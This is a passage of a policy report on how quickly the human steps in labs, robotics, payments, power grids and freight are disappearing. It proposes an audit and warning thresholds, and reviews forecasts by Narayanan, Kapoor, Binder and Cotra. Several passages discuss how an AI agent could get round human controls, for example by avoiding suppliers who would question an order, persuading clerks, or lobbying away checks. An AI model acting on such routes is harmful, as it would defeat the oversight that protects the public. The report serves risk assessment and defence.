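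But Hugging Face had security staff and software looking for intruders, and still took about two days to remove this one. A supplier of machine parts probably has nobody checking whether customers will misuse them, and may see only ordinary orders. Physical harm, such as a blackout, is often obvious once it happens, but by then it may be too late to prevent.

Problems in a physical plan would also be harder to find afterwards. Anthropic found its incidents within a day because it could search the records of all its test runs together. The records of a physical plan might consist of invoices at six suppliers, a courier's delivery notes and a painter's memory of a phone call. An investigator would need to know which companies to ask, and some might refuse to share customer records without a court order.

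Containment would also be different for physical goods. Hugging Face could cancel stolen credentials and rebuild the affected servers remotely, but someone who discovers a dangerous order after delivery has to find out where the goods are and whether anybody has used them.

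## Measuring how many human steps remain

A yearly survey of how many people handle each ordinary order, and what each of them sees, would show how quickly human steps are disappearing. An investigator tracing a dangerous order would want the same details about that order. Nobody seems to publish such a survey, and even specialists rarely record the information. The review *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, for example, has a table of biology projects with columns for hardware and software but none for what people did.

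### A yearly step audit

A step audit could fill the gap. The design that follows is a new proposal, though it borrows from existing benchmarks. Each year, an auditor would give an AI agent the same three harmless tasks:

- Mix dyes in a laboratory until they match a target colour.
- Order a custom plastic bracket and have it delivered to an office.
- Move a pallet of bottled water from a warehouse in Dallas to one in Houston.

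The colour task comes from *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues, 2023). At Argonne National Laboratory, software chose amounts of four dyes, robots mixed them, a camera photographed the result, and the software tried again. The dyes are inert, so many kinds of lab could run the test safely. It still includes the main parts of a real experiment.

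For each task, the auditor would:

1. Fix the start and the required result, such as a bracket on the desk that matches its drawing to within 0.2 mm.
2. Run the task ten times and record when each step begins and ends.
3. List everything a person did, on site or remotely, and how long the task waited for it.
4. Class each human step as an incidental inefficiency or a deliberate control.
5. Note what each person could see: the whole plan, one order, or only an object to carry.
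6. Repeat the task a year later with the same suppliers, and also by whichever route now needs the fewest people.

The auditor also needs a rule for what counts as one step. If a technician loads twenty plates in one visit, that could be one step or twenty. Counting visits makes more sense, because each visit gives the technician roughly one chance to notice something odd. One-off work, such as writing a protocol, belongs in a separate list. It would add almost nothing to the count per run if it were spread over a thousand runs, yet the person who wrote the protocol may have understood the experiment better than anyone else involved.

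A customer can't see how many people handle an order inside a factory, so the auditor would need suppliers to cooperate. Where they refuse, the auditor should report a range for the number of people involved. The auditor should also withhold the names of the least-supervised suppliers, since a list of them would help someone planning harm.

### Seven indicators

Existing data cover parts of what an audit would record, with large gaps.

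| Indicator | Definition | Closest public data | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps per task | Separate actions by people that the task waits for | Lists of staff roles in some research papers | Counts |
| Unattended running time | Median and longest stretch without human input | Single runs reported by laboratories | Ordinary and failed runs |
| Interventions per hour or mile | Times a person helps, divided by all hours or miles | Waymo's reports to California | Comparable figures for robots and laboratories |
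| People per machine | Staff on duty in every role, divided by machines working | Waymo's figure of one remote assistant for every 43 cars | Cleaners, mechanics and loaders |
| Purchases without a final human click | Share of agents' purchases, by number and by value | Totals for x402 payments | Whether a person approved each one |
| Set-up time for a new device | Staff hours from delivery to first correct use | Trials by Anthropic's partners | Independent trials |
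| Elapsed time | Time from instruction to a checked result | Research papers, with varying start dates | Waiting separated from processing |

Waymo's figures are the best here, because a regulator requires regular reports with consistent definitions. Most of the other figures come from organisations that chose when to measure and whether to publish.

Ginsburg and colleagues suggest two measures of unattended operation. One is the longest time an experiment runs without human input, and their best result was 8 hours 12 minutes. The other is the number of commands the machines complete in a row without help, which reached 387. Each measure makes up for a weakness in the other, because a slow machine can run for a long time while doing little, and adding a second dye-mixing robot would increase the number of commands but might shorten the run.

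The purchase indicator similarly needs two versions, one based on the number of purchases and one on the amount spent. Suppose an agent makes 100 one-cent payments by itself and one $500 purchase that a person approves. About 99% of its purchases went through without a person's final approval, but they account for only 0.2% of the money spent. Card networks could probably publish both figures, since their mandates record whether the cardholder wants to approve each purchase.

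### Existing scales

Researchers often rate automated labs by levels of autonomy, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. In an early version, which *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) adapts from Beal and Rogers, a lab counts as self-driving from level three, where each set of results leads to the next design without a break. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) presents a more recent scale for systems based on language models. It starts with systems that only give advice, and at its fourth level a system has to run experiments as well as choose them, within a predefined safe domain.

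These scales can give the same lab different ratings. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) places A-Lab, the materials lab in Berkeley, at the fourth of five levels. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which proposes a scale for large national facilities, uses A-Lab as its example of level five. It also argues that level five would be an unacceptable risk at facilities shared by many research groups, because a failure there would have such serious consequences. A facility may therefore stay at level four deliberately, as a safeguard, so a lower rating doesn't always mean slow progress.

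A single autonomy level also doesn't show which work people still do. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* sets out six levels, from zero to five. At level two, scientists plan the experiments and program the machines. At level four, they set a research direction and an AI agent plans the experiments. In the GPT-5 project at Ginkgo's lab, GPT-5 designed the experiments, as at level four, but staff wrote the machines' protocols, as at level two. None of the six levels covers restocking, so a lab could reach level five while people still restocked its supplies.

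For vehicles, the traditional measure is the disengagement, when a self-driving system hands control to a person or a person takes over. California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) argues that miles per disengagement has become a target that companies can easily manipulate. A company could double its score by testing on quieter roads. Fixed tasks make such manipulation harder because everyone has to cover the same route.

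The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced in 2025, tests agents on remote projects that freelancers have already completed for pay. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The audit could judge finished products in the same way. But agents in the Index deliver only files, so a high score doesn't show whether someone would still have to carry, load or inspect something.

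### Scoring the Ginkgo and AutoDNA experiments

Even the two most detailed lab studies, GPT-5's work at Ginkgo and the run in which AutoDNA stored a quotation in DNA, do not fully report how many human steps remain.

| | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | AutoDNA's storage run |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | 480 plates in six rounds | One sentence written and read back |
| Elapsed time | Six months | 162.9 hours |
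| Machine steps | No figure | 9,365 |
| Human steps | No count; staff loaded and unloaded materials | No count; people restocked reagents |
| Longest unattended stretch | No figure | No figure |
| Help after faults | No count | "A few" equipment failures across the study |
| Who wrote the control code | Staff | An AI agent |
| Staff hours | No figure | No figure |
| Automatic check before running | Whether the lab could run the design | Whether the code worked in a simulation |

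Smith and colleagues report that each plate at Ginkgo had its own source plate of ingredients, so at least 960 plates went into the machines. Loading that many would have taken between 48 visits, if staff always loaded twenty at a time, and 960, if they loaded one at a time. The total number of human steps was higher, because staff also did other work.

AutoDNA's 9,365 steps and Argonne's 387 commands aren't directly comparable because the two labs counted different things. Wu and colleagues counted every use of a basic machine function in AutoDNA, such as setting a temperature, while Ginsburg and colleagues counted a series of actions by one Argonne instrument as a single command. We also don't know how often people restocked AutoDNA. If they did so every six hours, its longest unattended stretch was shorter than Argonne's in 2023, when a robot called Barty refilled the dyes.

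Besides restocking at AutoDNA, people helped with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results, Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, drawing on the version in *Nature*. Those failures may have happened in other experiments, but they make it a little less certain that the thousands of steps described earlier ran smoothly.

Nearly all the known human steps in both studies were incidental. After another scientist questioned AutoDNA's lack of oversight, Haibo Chen, one of its developers, said the lab would need a biosecurity plan in which people explicitly authorise experiments and can pause them. This plan would add human steps and make the lab safer, so a good audit can't treat every fall in the count as progress.

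### How the figures can mislead

Suppose moving the pallet takes eight human steps. Five are incidental: booking, loading, driving, unloading and invoicing. Three are deliberate: checking who the customer is, inspecting the truck and checking the seal on arrival. One haulage company automates booking, driving and invoicing, while another drops the three checks. Both now report five human steps, although only the first still makes the checks. The audit should therefore publish the two classes separately and never add them up.

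People can also remain part of a process after they leave the building. In a telerobotics study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Wu and colleagues had operators recover a robotic arm from three kinds of fault, including a dropped glass vial. The operators steered the arm with a 3D mouse while watching video from a camera on its wrist. A lab that worked this way could truthfully report that nobody had entered the room for a week. The audit therefore counts anyone who sends a command as a human step, wherever they are.

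Remote rescue will probably matter for some time. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes "dark laboratories", which are meant to keep running and handle faults on their own, but calls robust recovery immature.

Record runs are misleading because laboratories choose which ones to report. If each command had a 1% chance of failing, a run of 387 commands would succeed about once in 49 attempts. A lab that tried every day for two months would probably succeed at least once, even though a typical run would stop after about 70 commands. Dividing total commands by total interventions, with failed runs included, better measures how much help the machines need.

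One fully automated supplier barely changes an average, so the audit should report the route that involves the fewest people alongside the average.

Self-reported success also needs an outside check. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes reliably carrying out planned operations from producing claims that survive scrutiny, and finds that evaluations mostly measure the former. A-Lab's corrected paper illustrates the difference. In the audit, someone other than the supplier should measure the bracket.

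Elapsed time depends on when measurement starts. Scientific American reported two months for the Ginkgo project, but that figure covers only half the rounds. Comparing it with a six-month project next year would wrongly suggest that labs had become three times slower.

### Readings that should count as warnings

The following thresholds are proposals too, and the exact numbers are less important than fixing them before the results arrive:

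- **A lost control.** A deliberate control disappears from any of the three tasks and nothing replaces it, whatever happens to the total.
- **Nobody who understands.** No person in the chain sees both what the customer asked for and what the machines made.
- **A weekend alone.** A lab runs a procedure that is new to it from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, and recovers from at least one fault without help from anyone, including remote operators.
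- **Faster than a response.** The quickest route takes less time than people need to act. Services Australia took about five and a half days to act on OpenAI's email, which is a reasonable starting figure.
- **Set-up without a specialist.** An agent connects an unfamiliar instrument and uses it correctly within a day, with no expert involved.
- **Approval in advance by default.** A major payment scheme stops asking for a final click unless the user requests one.

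Shops already deliver many stock goods in less than five and a half days, so the speed threshold is useful mainly for custom parts and laboratory work. The default matters for payments because many people never change default settings. Several payment schemes already offer approval in advance as an option, but people who don't turn it on must still click to approve each payment.

Some measurements that attract attention shouldn't count as evidence that fewer human steps remain. Sales of humanoid robots can triple while few of the robots go to factories or warehouses. A new record for unattended running is also weak evidence if the lab has run the same procedure for years, because people may have spent months preparing the run.

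A warning should also lead to an agreed response. If a control has disappeared, the supplier could have a month to restore it or show that a replacement catches the same bad orders. The auditor could test either one by placing a harmless order that the old check would have stopped, such as one from a customer with a false address.

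## Forecasts of how quickly the friction argument weakens

Nobody has run a step audit yet, so forecasts of how quickly human steps will disappear rely on other evidence. They range from a few years to several decades, and much of the disagreement is about how soon AI will be able to do nearly everything a skilled person can.

### The case for decades

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society. They call this their median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. Besides the speed limits described earlier, they argue that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace. They also argue that new knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies won't let companies speed up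 at will.

*Lab vs. Life*, a blog post about the essay, argues that this forecast depends on a prediction that there is no fast route to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies, and on people choosing to keep supervising AI even when it is tempting to stop. The post suggests that a few start-ups or lightly regulated countries could undermine this choice by outcompeting more careful rivals, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. Many Claude Code users have already stopped approving individual actions, although usually for work they can undo.

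*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the spread of AI is better compared with that of smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off within years, than with that of personal computers. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. Its main objection is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not the technology they are adopting.

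### AI that removes the friction itself

Some people who expect faster change think advanced AI would itself remove friction. In their view, it would be as good as the best human scientists, consultants, salespeople and lobbyists, and companies could run millions of copies. A hesitant firm could get a free AI consultant to plan the change and a free month's trial of AI workers that would learn their jobs by shadowing staff. AI lobbyists could try to weaken regulations that blocked the change.

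This argument assumes an AI system that learns from limited experience at least as well as a top human expert. If such a system existed, much of the conclusion would follow, since integration is slow largely because there are too few skilled people to do it. But the argument includes no estimate of when such a system will arrive, and its supporters accept that friction will matter for AI in the foreseeable future.

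Existing systems do a little of this work. AutoDNA, for example, wrote its own control code. But Luna's lapses as a manager suggest that agents are still far less capable than the AI this argument depends on.

Even that AI would not remove every delay. It could quickly fix incidental inefficiencies, such as incompatible instruments, but it would have to find a way around deliberate controls or persuade somebody to remove them. It could shorten a 20-hour incubation only by finding a different method.

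### Robots that build robots

A middle view is that AI can't greatly speed up the physical world until machines do the physical work too, but that this would take years and not decades. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the most detailed estimate. He assumes that developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. He then calculates how fast an economy without human workers could grow:

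1. American government tables for 2017 show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables show the machines and buildings each one uses.
2. Robots and computer chips replace the workers. They become ordinary products that the economy makes for itself.
3. The economy uses its output to build more factories, machines and robots.
4. A method from the mathematician John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand.

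Output doubles about once a year, or in "well under two years" when Binder includes construction time. If half of the output goes to people instead of new machines, output doubles every 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because a new factory is useless without workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take longer, several years, because the American economy produces too little machinery and raw metal to switch to this kind of growth at once. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

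These figures assume AGI. Binder writes that current systems are not close to it and that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed him for the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026). Someone who reposted it commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

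Some of the delays described earlier would also have to shrink. New American power projects typically take more than five years just to connect to the grid, so electricity generation could hardly double in four years under the present rules. Humanoid shipments would have to grow about 200-fold to reach ten million a year, from the roughly 50,000 that Counterpoint expects for 2026, although Binder's robots needn't be humanoid.

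Binder also considers a case where people must still do one task in twenty. Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one. Amdahl's law gives the same 20-fold limit on speedup when a twentieth of a process's original time can't be shortened. Binder thinks a 20-fold expansion would take long enough for the last tasks to be automated. But if those tasks are inspections or approvals, automating them would remove controls that people may want to keep.

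An industrial explosion would be conspicuous because people would see the factories and power stations being built. A harmful plan also doesn't require one, and might need only a few robots or hired workers. Binder's dates are therefore a better guide to when most human steps could become optional than to when the first dangerous chain of actions could be completed without them.

### What would change Narayanan's mind

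In their 2025 debate, Cotra and Narayanan discussed what evidence would change their views. Narayanan named several observations that would be strong evidence against slow change, and some can now be checked against events.

| Evidence that would move Narayanan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A general assistant that can send emails and book flights, and works well enough that people want to use it, by 2025 or 2026 | Partly met. OpenAI's agents can shop, but its wallet requires approval for every purchase |
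| A real-world skill that developers teach an AI system mostly in the lab | Partly met. Figure trained the lowest layer of its robots' control software in simulation |
| AI companies letting AI lead teams, buy supplies and move large sums | Unclear. Binder reports that researchers at leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code, but that is much narrower |
| Attackers gaining more than defenders as AI improves | Unclear. Agents broke into several organisations in 2026, but defenders also used AI, and nobody publishes a regular measure |

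Narayanan called the third of these "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views. It is the hardest for outsiders to check. Cotra worries that companies will use AI mainly to speed up AI research, so that the rest of the world sees little change until very capable systems arrive all at once. She and Narayanan both support rules requiring companies to disclose how they use AI internally.

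Cotra would be less worried if AI turned out to need billions of examples for each new job. Harmful uses would then start small, and people could practise responding to them. The evidence on robots is mixed, since π0.7 can attempt unfamiliar tasks but succeeds at them less often.

### AI in forecasting tournaments

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that are easier to check. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that the same will hold for persuading people to act against their own interest. They reason that the world's randomness makes some errors unavoidable, and that skilled people are already close to the minimum error possible.

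Better forecasting could weaken the friction argument, because an agent that could predict which supplier would question an order could avoid that supplier. AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that humans were still ahead but projected that AI could pass its general community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters.

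On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A year earlier, one of the bots in the summer tournament came 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the July result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific:

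- The human scores come from 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They usually work in teams, which do better.
- An AI system may be copying. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had seen.
- Some questions are about sport or the weather, which don't test geopolitical judgement.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the 2024 comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Tournament wins are also inconclusive. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares recent results to exhibition matches.

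AI could match skilled forecasters without refuting Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If skilled people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. *AI is Not Normal Technology* claimed that events were already proving the prediction wrong, but its evidence was that AI still trailed superforecasters by about 20% and was catching up. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts that it will be clear within a year or two whether AI levels off near the best humans or moves well beyond them.

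Tournament questions also differ from those an agent would need to answer when planning a series of actions. The agent would need conditional forecasts, such as whether anyone will ask questions if it orders from a particular supplier. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, tests about a year earlier found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and experts think AI still trails the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

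### Persuasion and self-interest

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. The people being persuaded rated a policy, chatted for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat on a neutral topic. AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters coached with the AI that had beaten them were still less persuasive than the AI.

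AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters.

In the last experiment, AI and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised about 21p more per person than a neutral chat did, while the canvassers raised 7p more. This still doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people often give to charity voluntarily, so donating isn't acting against self-interest in the sense they meant. They made the same point in 2025 about an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus.

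Their prediction therefore stands, but it may be too narrow to support the friction argument. A clerk who ships a suspicious order usually isn't acting against their own interest, because shipping orders is their job. An agent would only have to make the order sound reasonable. The people in the experiments were poor at spotting false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

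AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. The fading matters for an election campaign, but much less for an approval that somebody gives only once. But a clerk has less time to chat than a paid volunteer and may be more suspicious. A supplier could also remove much of AI's advantage by asking customers to explain unusual orders in a short form and checking the facts before replying.

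### Estimates for five channels

The estimates in the table below are this report's own judgements, based on the evidence in earlier sections. They assume that AI keeps improving at about its recent pace without becoming AGI in Binder's sense before 2033, and that no war or worldwide ban intervenes. Each percentage is the chance that the statement will be true by the end of the given year.

| Channel | 2028 | 2032 | Faster if | Slower if |
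|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Customers' AI agents can design and run common experiments at three or more commercial labs, while staff load materials (80%) | A lab runs a procedure new to it for a weekend and recovers from a fault without help (55%) | Robots learn to restock and repair | Misuse leads to strict customer checks |
| Robots | General-purpose robots do a few repeated jobs at more than 100 factories and warehouses, with regular human help (65%) | One robot does ten different odd jobs in a lab or stockroom and needs help less than once a day (40%) | Hands become cheap and durable | A trade dispute cuts off Chinese supply |
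| Payments | A major scheme stops asking for a final click by default, at least for small purchases (65%) | Most of the money that agents spend needs no final click (60%) | Users bear the losses from mistakes | Banks or AI companies bear them |
| Grids | No large operator lets a language-model agent switch high-voltage equipment without approving each action (90%) | At least one operator does, within fixed limits (35%) | People blame a blackout on slow manual switching | People blame a blackout on AI |
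| Freight | Driverless trucks run regularly in at least five American states, with people loading most of them (70%) | On at least one route, a pallet travels between warehouses without anyone loading, driving or unloading it (60%) | National rules replace state rules | A driverless truck causes a fatal crash |

Payments could change fastest because a company can alter a default setting overnight. Grid operators have more reason to wait because a mistake could cut power to millions of people.

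The robot estimates are the least certain, because few companies publish how often their robots need help. For freight, the trucks already exist, so most of the uncertainty is about loading and the law.

The 2028 estimates are more reliable than those for 2032 because they mostly extend something a company already sells or is testing. The ten statements aren't independent, since a breakthrough in reliability could make several come true early and one serious accident could delay several.

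If AGI arrived in 2028, the 2032 estimates for payments and laboratories should rise the most, because better software could quickly remove much of what limits both. The robot estimate should rise less, since even Binder expects robot production to take a few years to build up.

### What could add friction

Accidents can quickly bring human steps back, as when Cruise lost its licence. Laws can add steps too, as California's rule on automated dismissals will. Other workers might win terms like the American dockworkers' ban on fully automated terminals if they can stop something employers need.

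Hardware could become scarcer before it becomes plentiful. In Binder's forecast, investors compete for machine tools, construction workers and robot parts, so prices of physical goods rise at first. He thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. An agent ordering a custom part in those years could therefore wait longer than it would today, and more people might handle its order.

Binder doubts that regulation can stop the process for good, because any country that allowed robots would become much richer than those that banned them. That may be true over several decades. But he treats a few years of delay as unimportant compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Those years could matter a great deal for safety, because governments could use them to require DNA suppliers and automated labs to check their customers.

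Strict rules may come only after an accident. In the debate with Cotra, Narayanan said that SB 1047, a fairly weak Californian AI safety bill, provoked a strong backlash, and he expected stronger measures to meet more opposition. Rules that follow an accident tend to focus on whatever caused it. If a driverless truck kills someone, regulators may restrict trucks but are unlikely to look at how laboratories check their customers.

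Private companies may add checks sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues expect online platforms to tighten identity checks as AI becomes more powerful, which would make it harder for a persuasive agent to reach people. But extra approval requests would help little if people approved them as readily as Claude Code's testers did.

### Routine tasks and catastrophic ones

All the estimates in the table are for routine work. Companies automate tasks that many customers want, such as moving pallets or running standard tests, because they can spread the cost over thousands of orders. A catastrophic plan might need steps that few legitimate customers want, such as obtaining a restricted material or running a procedure no commercial lab has run before, so companies have less reason to automate them. Some of these steps also have controls designed to stop people who deliberately try to evade them.

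Friction should therefore fall later for catastrophic tasks than for routine ones, unless tools become general enough to handle work they weren't set up for. The statements in the table about a lab running a new procedure and a robot doing ten odd jobs matter most here. A payment scheme that lets an agent buy printer paper without a person's final click matters much less, because a person who wants to cause harm can approve the purchase anyway.

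Cotra has a reason to expect the first disaster to come before AI replaces the last human worker. Full replacement could take decades because even the most cautious hospital or law firm would have to adopt AI, whereas a single user who ignores the rules could cause a disaster while most of the economy has barely changed.

Both arguments could be right about different plans. A plan that combines ordinary goods and errands becomes easier as routine friction falls, but one that requires growing a dangerous virus still has to get past DNA screening, where the supplier uses it, and past specialists who can recognize what is being made.

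Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine a trial showing that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox, including how to order the DNA and avoid customer checks. Narayanan said he would prefer to strengthen those checks and material screening. But he could also see a case for some kind of pause in AI development if the evidence were compelling and a pause would keep the capability from attackers. The closest real trial, which tested laboratory novices, found no benefit from AI, but it used models from mid-2025.
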